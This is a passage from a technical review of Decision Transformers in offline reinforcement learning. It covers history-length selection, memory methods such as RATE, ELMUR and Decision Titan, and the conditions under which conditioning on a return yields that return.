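History can also do harm when the model interprets it correctly. Suppose two recorded trajectories pass through the same state M. One starts in A and earns a reward of 1 on the way to M and 9 afterwards. The other starts in B and earns 1 on the way to M and 2 afterwards. An agent now starts in B with a target return of 10, so when it reaches M it still needs to earn 9 to meet the target.

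The window gives the model conflicting evidence. In the data, a history of B and M always precedes the action that earned 2, while a return-to-go of 9 always precedes the action that earned 9. The two never occur together in the data, and the model may well continue the poor trajectory. If it received only M and the 9, the data would clearly favour the better action. Switching trajectories like this is a simple case of stitching.

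Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023), in *Elastic Decision Transformer*, therefore let the model choose how much history to use at each timestep. They give the network an additional output that estimates the highest return-to-go available after a given history. Ordinary squared error would produce the average return instead, so they use expectile regression, which weights errors unequally:

loss = 0.99 × (actual − estimate)² if the actual return is above the estimate

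loss = 0.01 × (actual − estimate)² if it is below

In the example, returns of 9 and 2 follow M alone equally often. The estimate with the smallest loss is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 2 = 8.93, whereas ordinary squared error would give 5.5.

| Where the agent came from | Estimate from M alone | Estimate from both states | Chosen history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.93 | 9 | Both states |
| B | 8.93 | 2 | M alone |

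An agent that came from A keeps its history, and one that came from B drops it. In the full method, the program tries history lengths up to about 20 timesteps, in increments of two, and keeps the one with the highest estimate.

It then chooses which return to request. The network predicts a probability for each possible return, and the program multiplies each probability by exp(κR) to favour high returns, where R is the return on a reduced scale and κ is 10. Kumar, Peng and Levine derived the same weighting, with 1/β in place of κ. The program samples a return from the reweighted probabilities and predicts an action for it, so the user doesn't have to set a target.

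On the medium and medium-replay data for the three walking robots, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method that avoids estimating the value of unseen actions. The 52.5 is unusually low for the Decision Transformer. On the same six datasets, it averaged 61.7 in the original paper and 64.5 in the study by Bhargava and colleagues, and the latter score is slightly higher than the elastic version's.

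Wu and colleagues provide a better test by comparing versions of their own model that differ only in the choice of history. The comparison includes two datasets for Ant, a four-legged robot.

| Dataset | Always 20 timesteps | Always 5 timesteps | Variable length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 63.6 ± 5.2 | 57.8 ± 7.0 | 63.5 ± 5.8 |
| Walker2d, medium | 65.6 ± 11.7 | 62.6 ± 14.3 | 72.8 ± 6.2 |
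| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.0 ± 0.4 | 42.3 ± 0.8 | 42.5 ± 0.9 |
| Ant, medium | 90.8 ± 16.0 | 95.6 ± 8.0 | 97.9 ± 8.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 67.6 ± 27.7 | 62.6 ± 26.9 | 89.0 ± 8.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 64.5 ± 12.9 | 44.3 ± 8.7 | 74.8 ± 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 33.5 ± 8.0 | 36.4 ± 7.4 | 37.8 ± 1.5 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 80.0 ± 17.0 | 82.3 ± 15.9 | 92.0 ± 4.1 |
| Average | 63.5 | 60.5 | 71.3 |

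A fixed short history did worse on average than a long one, and a variable-length history did better than both. The gains were largest on the mixed medium-replay data, as we would expect from the explanation, and the spread across seeds also fell sharply there.

It is less clear that the model gains by dropping poor histories. If it did, it should choose short histories more often on the mixed medium-replay data than on the medium data. In the main text, Wu and colleagues report the reverse, with more short histories on medium data and a nearly even spread of lengths on medium-replay data. Their appendix, which covers more robots, reports that the lengths chosen on medium-replay data are concentrated at the short end. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so the higher scores are better established than the reason for them.

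The method also depends on accurate estimates. When Wu and colleagues moved the weights of 0.99 and 0.01 towards equality on Hopper's medium-replay data, the score fell and the spread grew. Picking the highest of several estimates favours those that are too high, much as taking the maximum does in Q-learning. This may be why a coarser search, with lengths four timesteps apart, worked better than a finer one. Wu and colleagues suggest the coarser search made the estimates less vulnerable to noise.

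The advantage held when one network learned several tasks. After training on the medium-replay data of all four robots together, the elastic version averaged 69.1, compared with 58.8 for IQL and 47.8 for the Decision Transformer. With a single network for all the games, the elastic version outscored the Decision Transformer in 15 of 20 Atari games.

### A window full of the model's own actions

In training, every window comes from a recorded trajectory. In a rollout, the model's first action becomes part of the input for its second, and after K timesteps all the actions in the window are its own. A small mistake therefore changes both the robot's state and the history the model uses to choose its next action. This adds to the compounding errors of ordinary behaviour cloning, where a mistake affects only the state.

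Past actions can be particularly misleading. Suppose a recorded controller changes its action in only 5% of timesteps. A network that repeats the previous action is right 95% of the time without using the state. All its errors occur when the robot needs to do something new, and in a rollout it may never change its action.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) describes this "copycat" behaviour in robots that learn from demonstrations. It is an example of a spurious correlation, in which a feature of the history tends to occur with the expert's action without causing it. *BPP* (2026), also on robot imitation, calls such correlations the conventional explanation for why learning from histories is difficult.

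A policy can also depend on its earlier actions less than the expert did. The remedy in the 2025 paper is to train the policy to predict past actions as well as future ones, so that it learns how they are connected. But *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) tested this kind of training separately and found only limited advantages, which did not hold across different amounts of data.

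Those policies imitate demonstrations without a target return, but past actions can hurt a Decision Transformer too. When Kim and colleagues left the actions out of the input, its score on Hopper's medium-replay data rose from 82.2 to 85.6, and their filter model's score rose from 88.7 to 94.2. They suspect the cause is the jerkiness of the recorded actions rather than copying.

### Choosing a window by its prediction errors

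Gautam and colleagues looked for a way to detect an unfamiliar window while the agent is acting. They trained a separate network on recorded data to predict the next state from the window and the chosen action. Then they ran an ordinary Decision Transformer in Maze2D, a D4RL task in which the agent must reach a goal in a maze. In the medium maze, the prediction error rose above its normal range and stayed there for long stretches.

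Their Trust Guided Decision Transformer uses such errors to choose the length of the history. For this, the transformer must also learn to predict the next state, and a critic, trained beforehand with IQL, must estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. The critic also slightly influences the actions that the transformer learns.

Before any rollout, the program sets a threshold. It runs the model on recorded trajectories that it held out from training, measures the squared error of each next-state prediction, and averages the errors over 10 timesteps at a time. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these averages, so only 5% of them exceed it. During a rollout, each timestep has five steps:

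1. The model proposes an action from each of four histories, consisting of the last 1, 5, 10 and 20 timesteps.
2. The program rejects every history length whose average error over the previous 10 timesteps exceeds the threshold.
3. The critic estimates the value of the actions from the remaining lengths, and the agent takes the best one. If no length remains, it uses the action from a single timestep.
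4. The program observes the next state and compares it with the prediction from each of the four histories, given the action that the agent actually took.
5. It updates the four average errors for use at the next timestep.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.05.

| Length of history | Average error | Critic's value for the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 5.4 |
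| 20 | 0.09 | 6.2 |

The critic alone would choose the action predicted from 20 timesteps of history. The trust rule rejects the 10- and 20-timestep histories, then chooses the action predicted from 5 timesteps.

To measure the effect of this rule, Gautam and colleagues tested the same trained model in four setups. One always used the full window of 20 timesteps. Another used the full window but reset to a single timestep whenever the error exceeded the threshold. A third used the critic to choose among all four lengths, which resembles the idea behind the Elastic Decision Transformer. The table gives normalised scores and, for the medium maze, the share of timesteps with an error above the threshold.

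| Task | Full window | Reset to length 1 | Critic alone | Trust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 56.3 | 58.2 | 60.1 | 68.6 |
| Timesteps above the threshold | 30.1% | 11.5% | 28.7% | 8.6% |
| Maze2D, small maze | 85.9 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Average of the nine walking datasets | 84.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 86.3 |

The trust rule gained 4 to 9 points over the critic alone in the mazes, but only about 2 points on the walking robots. Gautam and colleagues attribute the larger gain in the mazes to mismatch, which has more time to build up in long tasks whose reward depends on late decisions. Small differences need some caution because repeated evaluations can differ by a few points. The paper's main results give the trust rule 66.1 on the medium maze instead of 68.6. The critic alone also scored slightly higher than the trust rule on 3 of the 22 tasks.

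Resetting greatly reduced the share of timesteps with high errors, yet surprisingly it scored below the full window on 20 of the 22 tasks. So a familiar window does not guarantee a good action, and discarding the whole history loses useful information. In the mazes, this could be the route followed by the recorded controller, which kept track of its waypoints. A run with a one-timestep window throughout would help show how much the history contributes, but Gautam and colleagues don't report one.

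Most of the improvement over the original Decision Transformer came from adding the critic and the next-state prediction in training, rather than from the choice of window. These additions raised the score on the medium maze from 8.7 to about 56 with the full window, and the trust rule added the last 12 points.

A high prediction error also doesn't always mean that the window is the problem. An agent in an unfamiliar part of the maze may predict badly from any history. The error may then exceed the threshold at all four window lengths, and the rule falls back on a single timestep, which doesn't fix the cause.

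Gautam and colleagues state three limitations. The threshold comes from recorded trajectories, but the errors in a rollout depend on the model's own earlier actions, so the 5% figure is not guaranteed to hold in a rollout. They tested only tasks whose states are lists of numbers, and the errors may behave differently with images or in an environment that changes over time. Finally, four proposals require four passes through the network, which raised the time per action from 0.62 to 2.48 milliseconds. The added delay is negligible for a model this small but would matter for a larger one that has to act quickly.

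## What if the decision depends on something older than the window?

Choosing among several history lengths doesn't help if the relevant fact is older than the longest of them. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) gives the example of a robot that adds salt while cooking pasta. Once the salt dissolves, the robot can't see whether it has already added any, and without a record of having done so, it may keep adding more. This is a memory problem because the present decision depends on a past observation or action.

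Now suppose that diners rate the dish an hour later, and the robot has to learn which of its many actions ruined it. This is a problem of credit assignment, which means working out which past action led to a given reward. Both problems involve long gaps in time and are easy to confuse, but a short window affects them very differently.

### Credit can cross any distance

The training program adds up each return-to-go over the rest of the trajectory, not just over the window. If the robot puts in five spoonfuls of salt at timestep 5 and gets a rating of 2 at timestep 500, its only reward, the return-to-go at timestep 5 is already 2. Even a model with K = 1 can learn from this which amounts of salt tend to precede which ratings. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a in state s, given the return-to-go R̂:

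P(a | s, R̂) = P(a | s) × P(R̂ | s, a) / P(R̂ | s)

Suppose half of the recorded cooks used one spoonful and half used five. One spoonful led to a rating of 9 in 60% of cases, and five spoonfuls in 5%. When the user asks for a 9, the model should choose one spoonful with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.025), or about 92%. The calculation doesn't include the context length or the 495 timesteps in between. A longer gap can still make learning harder, because whatever happens in the meantime also affects the rating, so the model needs more data to pick out the effect of the salt.

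The model has no comparable way to see an observation older than the window. During a rollout, the return-to-go does reflect earlier rewards, because the program subtracts each one from the target. But it is a single number and contains no information about events that earned no reward.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, defined a length for each problem. A policy's memory length is the smallest n such that its actions depend only on the last n timesteps. A task's credit assignment length is the number of timesteps it takes, in the worst case, before the best action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives. They estimated both lengths for many existing tasks, including these:

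| Task | Memory length of the best policy | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, all reward at the end | 1 | Whole episode |
| Key-to-Door | Short | Whole episode |
| Repeat First (keep repeating the first card shown) | 2 | 1 |
| Passive T-Maze | Whole episode | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | Whole episode | Whole episode |

The entry for the walking robots helps explain why delaying the reward barely hurt the Decision Transformer on D4RL. The final reward is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the robot's next action can't change the part it has already earned, so the best action still depends only on the current state.

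Repeat First is an exception to the rule that old observations are lost. An episode can last 831 timesteps, but the agent needs a memory of only two, because it can copy its own previous action. Information can therefore remain available in a short window for a long time if the agent's actions keep repeating it.

### What Key-to-Door tested

Chen and colleagues used Key-to-Door, the grid world with a key in the first room and a door in the last, to test credit assignment. With 10,000 random walks as training data, the Decision Transformer and filtered cloning both succeeded in about 95% of attempts, and CQL in 13%. With 1,000 random walks, of which only about 31 would have succeeded, the Decision Transformer reached 71.8%, filtered cloning 69.9% and CQL 13.1%.

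This is good evidence that hindsight solves the credit problem. Both successful methods use the outcome of each complete episode. Decision Transformer takes it as an input, and filtered cloning uses it to choose which episodes to imitate. The transformer's attention can't be the main reason for the success, because filtered cloning did equally well without returns-to-go.

The Key-to-Door result is weak evidence about memory, even though the window held the whole episode. In the first room the agent should fetch the key, and in the last room it should walk to the door whether or not it has the key. Ni and colleagues therefore list the task as one that needs little memory. A short window should do nearly as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

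Another experiment in the same grid world did require memory. Chen and colleagues trained the model to predict the return as the episode went on. In the last room, the return depends on whether the agent took the key earlier. The predicted chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key or reached the door, and the model's attention concentrated on those moments. The transformer can evidently use an old event that is still in its window, although here it did so to make a prediction rather than a decision.

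Ni and colleagues used two mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In a T-Maze, the agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where a cue from earlier in the episode determines whether it should turn left or right. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue at the start and receives a small immediate penalty for any delay in the corridor. In the active version, the cue is one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to read it brings no reward until the end of the episode, so the agent also faces a long-term credit assignment problem.

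The experiments used value-based agents that practised in the environment and had the entire episode as their context. Some used a transformer and others an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In the passive maze, the transformer agents solved corridors that required a memory of 1,500 timesteps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. More layers helped the transformer at lengths of around 100 but not beyond.

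A transformer therefore gave these agents access to old observations but did not solve their credit assignment problem. The test did not include the Decision Transformer, which handles credit assignment differently, through returns-to-go. But even the transformer agents' memory was limited. In a similar task with images, they did little better than guessing when they had to remember one of three colours for more than 120 timesteps.

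### A cue at step 1, a turn at step 100

Suppose an agent in a T-Maze sees the cue at timestep 1 and has to turn at timestep 100. With K = 20, the cue drops out at timestep 21, when the window covers timesteps 2 to 21. At the junction, the window covers timesteps 81 to 100, which look the same whatever the cue was.

If left and right were equally common in the data, the model's best prediction is 50% for each, so it turns correctly half the time. Asking for a higher return doesn't help, because a return of 1 followed left turns as often as right turns. More data doesn't help either, since no training window of 20 timesteps contains both the cue and the turn.

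Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, express the requirement as a correlation horizon:

horizon = timestep of the decision − last timestep of the cue + 1

Here the window must cover 100 − 1 + 1 = 100 steps, so K must be at least 100. That is 300 tokens, which a small model can easily handle. In their experiments, a Decision Transformer trained on corridors of 300 steps turned correctly every time, and its success rate stayed high when the training corridors had 600 or 900 steps. It failed whenever the horizon exceeded the window. If the length of the gap is known and moderate, a longer window is the simplest remedy.

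They also show how a careless test can hide the failure. A transformer agent with K = 14 did well in a maze where the horizon varied between 7 and 22, because the easier episodes raised its average. It failed when the horizon was always 22.

### Passing a summary forward

For longer gaps, a model can divide the trajectory into short segments and pass a summary from each segment to the next. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (RATE; Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023) stores this summary in m memory tokens and attaches the same tokens to both ends of each segment, so a segment of K timesteps becomes 3K + 2m tokens. Under the causal mask, the segment's tokens can attend to the memory at the front, and the copy at the back can attend to the whole segment and so take in new information. The output at the back becomes the memory for the next segment.

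In a long corridor, the cue enters the memory in the first segment, and the model must preserve it through many segments that contain nothing new. RATE does this with a filter that uses the old memory tokens to determine what to take from the new ones. With segments of 30 timesteps, RATE turned correctly in 90% of 900-step corridors, compared with 61% without the filter. The plain Decision Transformer turned correctly in 100% of corridors at 90 steps and 50% at 480 and 900.

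The team then replaced RATE's memory tokens with random noise during a rollout. The agent still walked to the junction but turned correctly only half the time, which is strong evidence that the tokens held the cue.

This failure can also occur outside a corridor. In one ViZDoom scenario, the agent sees a red or green pillar, which later disappears, and has to collect items of the same colour. The Decision Transformer scored 42.3 in green episodes and 7.2 in red ones, so it seems to have favoured green items regardless of the pillar's colour. RATE scored 44.7 and 38.2. A Decision Transformer given the colour as an extra input throughout the episode scored 57.2 and 55.3, so RATE's memory was still far from perfect.

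ELMUR, the method from the paper with the pasta example, gives every layer its own set of memory slots. Tokens can read all of the slots, but after each segment the model rewrites only the one it updated longest ago. Once all the slots are in use, it blends old and new contents:

new contents = λ × update + (1 − λ) × old contents

With 8 slots, segments of 10 timesteps and λ = 0.1, each slot changes once every 80 timesteps and keeps 90% of its contents each time. A stored cue would lose half its weight after about 530 timesteps, but it can last much longer because the model computes the new contents partly from the old ones and can copy the cue into them.

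Cherepanov and colleagues trained ELMUR on three segments of 10 timesteps, then tested it in T-Maze corridors of up to a million steps, 100,000 times its window. It turned correctly every time. But the T-Maze is an easy case for this design because there is only one cue to store. On a task in which a simulated robot arm has to remember a colour, ELMUR succeeded in 89% of attempts with three colours, 19% with five (about the same as guessing) and 23% with nine. Performance on the three-colour task also dropped sharply when ELMUR had too few slots for the number of segments.

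ELMUR learns by imitating demonstrations and, unlike RATE, doesn't use a target return. Both models help mainly on tasks that require memory. On 33 memory puzzles from the POPGym collection, ELMUR averaged 1.2, RATE 0.5 and the Decision Transformer −3.5. On 15 other POPGym tasks, which mostly require quick reactions, all three scored between 9.1 and 9.3.

State-space models instead compress the past into a fixed-size state, as an LSTM does, and update it at every timestep, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the episode. Decision Mamba, which uses such a model in place of attention, averaged 78.8 or 83.2 on the nine D4RL walking datasets, depending on the version, but those tasks hardly test memory. In the RATE team's T-Maze experiments, Decision Mamba failed to learn from training episodes of up to 900 steps.

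The LSTM failed there too, but when trained on corridors of at most 150 steps, it also worked in much longer ones. This suggests that the difficulty is in learning what to store, not in storing it. During training, the error signal from the junction has to pass back through every update of the state. If each update preserved 99% of the signal, 22% would remain after 150 steps and 0.01% after 900.

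### Weights that change while the agent acts

Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, store the past in the network's weights. One of the model's three layers contains a small additional network, M, which continues to learn during a rollout, while all other weights stay fixed. For each token, the model computes a key k, a value v and a query q, and it adjusts M to output v when it receives k. Later, a query that resembles k retrieves v. The adjustment uses gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks:

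step = γ × previous step − η × gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + step

η sets how strongly the model stores a token, and α sets how quickly it forgets. γ controls momentum, the share of the previous step that the model repeats. The model computes all three from its input. At the start of each episode, M returns to its initial weights.

Waide and Lieck tested Decision Titan in X-Maze, which extends the T-Maze from one cue to an ordered list. The agent receives up to ten digits, waits, and then must repeat them in order. It loses 1 point for each mistake, so a perfect return is 0, and guessing ten digits scores −9 on average. With a window of five timesteps, the model learned to repeat the list perfectly after waits of up to 100 timesteps, 20 times the window. In a simple T-Maze, a plain Decision Transformer with the same window could not recall a cue from six timesteps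 earlier.

After training on waits of 96 to 100 timesteps, Decision Titan still made no mistakes at 175. That result averages only two runs, because Waide and Lieck excluded three others that used the same position encoding but never learned the task. With a different encoding, all five runs learned the task but performed less well at longer waits. Some models also failed at waits shorter than those in training, perhaps because the stored signal takes time to build up.

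Training is unreliable because no error signal passes from one five-timestep chunk to an earlier one. The model can learn the link only if M happens to retain usable information about the digits. In each successful run, the score stayed at chance for a while and then jumped to perfect.

Momentum makes such a trace more likely to survive. In one successful run, α was about 0.3, so without momentum the weights would retain only 0.7²¹, or 0.06%, of a stored change after 21 updates. But with γ at about 0.95, the momentum contained 34% of the original step after 21 updates, and it added what remained of the step to the weights at every update. No run without momentum learned waits of around 50 or 100 timesteps in the usual training time.

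The model's success also depends on how the environment presents the cue. Waide and Lieck compared three versions, with lists of ten digits and waits of ten timesteps.

| Information about each digit's place in the list | Average return |
|---|---|
| Shown with the digit and again when the agent must repeat it | 0.00 |
| Shown only when the agent must repeat it | −0.16 to −0.72 |
| Not shown, only a signal to start repeating | −5.60 to −5.76 |

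A return of −5.6 means that the agent got about four of the ten digits right. To retrieve the third digit, the model has to produce a query that matches the key under which it stored that digit. This is easy if the input shows the digit's position both when the digit appears and when the agent must recall it, but few cues outside a test environment come with such labels. If the agent gets only a signal to start, nothing in the current input points to the third digit rather than the fourth.

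Waide and Lieck did not compare Decision Titan directly with RATE or ELMUR. ELMUR's million steps far exceed Decision Titan's 175, but ELMUR had to remember only a left-or-right cue, which is one bit of information, while Decision Titan had to remember ten digits, or about 33 bits. Waide and Lieck suspect that Decision Titan loses its memories because every update changes M a little, even when there is nothing to store. As the next step, they propose a selective memory, similar to ELMUR's, which leaves most of its slots untouched.

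### Several episodes in one window

A Decision Transformer starts each episode with an empty window, so its experience in one episode can't help it in the next. Algorithm Distillation, introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), removes this limitation. It records the learning histories of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled play. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the preceding observations, actions and rewards, including those from earlier episodes.

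Because the recorded agent keeps improving, the best prediction of its next action comes from a slightly better policy than the one in the window. On a new task, the transformer can therefore improve from episode to episode without changing its weights. It did so in tasks with rare rewards and tasks with images as input, and needed less experience than the algorithm that produced its training data. D4RL's medium-replay datasets are also learning histories, but each covers a single task, so a transformer could memorise the solution.

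Cherepanov and colleagues call this procedural memory, which means reusing a skill across episodes or tasks. A T-Maze tests declarative memory, which means recalling a fact from earlier in the same episode. An agent may have one without the other, so testing whether it adapts to new tasks doesn't show whether it can solve a T-Maze.

The window has to cover enough episodes to show improvement. A single episode shows how well the agent is playing but not whether it is getting better. If the recorded algorithm learned slowly, neighbouring episodes look alike, and even several may not be enough. The K needed therefore also depends on how long the episodes are. Four episodes of 20 timesteps fit into K = 80, but four full episodes of a walking robot need K = 4,000, which takes about 3,000 times as much computation per layer as K = 20.

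*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) identifies this dependence on long histories as the obstacle to using the method in complex environments, and uses recurrence to address it, as RATE did for single episodes. The Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer (2024), which Cherepanov and colleagues describe in their paper on RATE, instead stores pieces of earlier trajectories outside the window and retrieves those that resemble the current situation.

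## When does asking for a high return produce one?

A Decision Transformer learns which actions preceded each return in its data, but not whether those actions caused the return. Even with unlimited data and no training errors, it can therefore achieve a far lower return than the user requests.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a perfect model does. Its loss is smallest when it outputs the true frequency of each action among the recorded cases with the same state s and return-to-go g. Let β be the behaviour policy and π the trained model. There are two ways to write the chance that β takes action a in state s and then earns g:

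β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × π(a | s, g)

Dividing by P(g | s) gives the return-conditioned policy:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This rule explains the pasta example in the previous section. For a model with a longer window, s also includes the history in the window.

The factor β(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy chose action a in state s. An action it never chose has probability zero, whatever return the user requests. P(g | s, a) is the chance that a return of exactly g followed the action, which depends on luck and on how well the behaviour policy acted afterwards. P(g | s) is the overall chance of that return from state s. It is the same for every action and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If g never followed s in the data, P(g | s) is zero and the formula is undefined.

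Both methods learn from the returns that follow an action, but a value-based method estimates their average, while the return-conditioned policy uses the probability of only one particular return.

### A gamble

Suppose an agent has one decision to make. The safe action always pays 5. The risky action pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so it earns 1 on average. The data contains both actions equally often. If the user asks for 10, the formula gives

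π(risky | 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

| Requested return | Chance of the safe action | Chance of the risky action | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Asking for 10 earns, on average, a fifth of what asking for 5 earns. More data would not help, because every recorded 10 followed the risky action. A value-based method would compare the averages, 5 and 1, and choose the safe action. Filtered cloning has the same weakness as the Decision Transformer. Winning gambles make up 5% of the episodes, so a model that imitates the top 5% always gambles. One that imitates the top 10% gambles half the time and earns 3 on average.

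Asking for a high return can still select the best action when returns are random. Suppose two actions are equally common in the training data and have average returns of 5 and 3, both with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1. A return of 7 is then about 400 times as likely after the better action, so asking for 7 almost always selects it, although the agent receives 5 on average. The agent chooses the wrong action when one with a lower average return is more likely to produce an exceptionally high return.

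### When the action determines the outcome

The error disappears if each action has only one possible outcome. For a single decision, P(g | s, a) is then either 1 or 0, and the model chooses only actions whose return is exactly g.

The same holds over several timesteps if each reward is subtracted from the target. Any action the model chooses was followed in at least one recorded trajectory by rewards that add up to the rest of the target. The reduced target is therefore achievable from the next state, and this remains true until the episode ends with the requested return.

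Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a theorem that also allows for a little chance. It covers episodes of H timesteps with rewards between 0 and 1, and has three conditions:

1. **Coverage of the requested return.** From every initial state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with a probability of at least α.
2. **Near-deterministic dynamics.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state. The probability of anything else is at most ε. The initial state may be random.
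3. **Consistent targets.** The target in one state equals the reward received plus the target in the next state.

The theorem then limits how far the agent can fall short:

average requested return − average earned return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

With H = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 0.12 out of a possible return of 10. With H = 1,000 and the same α and ε, the limit is 1,200, which guarantees nothing because it is more than an episode could earn. If ε is 0, the shortfall is 0 for any return that the data covers, so a model acts optimally when its target is the best achievable return and the data covers that return.

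### Why the theorem needs its conditions

The bound depends on the ratio ε/α, which compares how often chance changes the outcome with how often the requested return occurs. If the two are similar, luck may account for most of the episodes with that return. In the gamble, with payments divided by 10 to fit the theorem, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05. The bound is 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall cannot exceed 1.

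A lower target solves the gamble, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no target works. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 in 90% of cases and the bad one in 10%, but the behaviour policy chose the good action only 10% of the time. Asking for 1 gives

π(good | 1) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The good action's higher success rate and the behaviour policy's preference for the bad action cancel out. The agent earns 0.5 on average, which is better than the 0.18 in the data but well below the 0.9 it could earn. The only other return in the data is 0, and asking for that makes the agent choose the good action even less often.

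The Decision Transformer usually subtracts each reward from the target return, which keeps the target consistent with what is left to earn. When chance is involved, however, this subtraction can encourage further gambling. Suppose the agent plays the first gamble twice with a total target of 10. It starts with the safe action 85% of the time, since two safe actions earn exactly 10. But if it starts with the risky action and loses, it still needs 10 with one round left, so it gambles again.

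Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. In another example from the paper, the agent first chooses between two branches. In the good branch, one action gives a reward of 1 per timestep, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. In the poor branch, one action gives a reward of 0.5 per timestep, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. In both branches, the agent receives no more reward after its first unrewarded action.

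A return of 3 takes three rewarded actions in the good branch, with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%, and six in the poor branch, with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Asking for 3 therefore mostly selects the poor branch. Only a return above H/2 clearly indicates the good branch, because the poor branch can't reach it. With H = 20, such a return would appear at most once in 10 billion episodes. A value-based method needs only enough examples of each transition, because it can combine them.

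### Experiments on coverage

Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks. They used a simulated point that moves on a plane with a goal region in the middle. The data consisted of 100 random walks of 400 timesteps, which tended to drift towards the top right. The researchers compared three reward functions:

| Reward function | Result for return-conditioned methods |
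|---|---|
| 1 in the goal region, falling gradually with distance | Good, but below IQL |
| 1 in the goal region, 0 elsewhere | Poor |
| 1 in the goal region, −1 in a surrounding ring, 0 elsewhere | No positive returns |

The ring is larger than the goal region, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more in the ring than it gains at the goal. Few recorded walks, if any, have a positive return for the model to learn from. The environment is deterministic, so chance can't explain the failure. The failure affected both return-conditioned methods, the Decision Transformer and the simple network from Emmons and colleagues.

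Value-based methods did better than return conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets tested. The gap was largest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and the recorded behaviour is highly random. These tasks also require stitching, so poor coverage may only partly explain the gap.

The Decision Transformer did well with 25 human demonstrations of a simulated hand turning a pen. The demonstrations already had high returns but covered few states, which made one of the value-based methods unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories, the value-based methods improved. Good coverage of returns therefore favours the Decision Transformer, while good coverage of states and actions favours value-based methods.

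Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a bound for finite datasets. In this bound, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the dataset's size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data.

### Repeated training with a little chance

The theorem concerns a fixed dataset. In upside-down reinforcement learning and the Online Decision Transformer, training adds the agent's own episodes to the data, so wrongly crediting actions for a lucky return can affect the next cycle of training. Researchers have constructed stochastic environments in which such training diverges.

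*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a more reassuring result for nearly deterministic environments. It shows that the learned policies and their returns depend continuously on the environment's transition probabilities at a deterministic environment, both after a finite number of training cycles and in the limit. A small enough amount of randomness therefore changes the policies and returns only slightly, in the mathematical sense the paper defines. The paper also derives the first explicit convergence and stability estimates for these methods.

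This is consistent with the gamble, where a rare win is enough to mislead the model. In the gamble, the requested return occurs only through luck, so it becomes rarer as chance decreases. If the requested return also occurs without luck, α stays well above zero as ε shrinks, and the bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues goes to zero with ε.

### Conditioning on average outcomes

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, also start from a gambling example. They argue that an agent can reliably achieve only outcomes that don't depend on chance events in the environment, although they later had to correct part of their theory. Their method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with an average:

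1. A network groups the trajectories into clusters. A second network tries to predict the next state from the current state, the action and the cluster. The first network learns to form clusters that don't help with this prediction, so they can't reveal how chance events turned out.
2. The program estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and this average.

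In the gamble, the clusters may separate safe actions from risky ones, but not wins from losses. Safe episodes get the label 5, and all risky episodes get the label 1, including those that paid 10. The user can now ask for the highest label and get the safe action.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not account for random rewards. It can also blend two very different behaviours if their average returns happen to be equal. They replace the return with z, a learned summary of what happens later in the trajectory. It may contain information about future actions, but must satisfy two constraints at every timestep:

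I(reward; z | history, state, action) = 0

I(next state; z | history, state, action) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. The constraints mean that once we know the history, state and action, also knowing z doesn't help to predict the reward or next state. In the gamble, z can indicate that the agent will take the risky action but not that it will win.

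Another network learns V(z), the average return of trajectories with a given z. Before acting, the program samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest V(z). Yang and colleagues prove that the agent will earn V(z) on average if the networks are perfect and the data reflects the environment's true probabilities. The method doesn't solve stitching.

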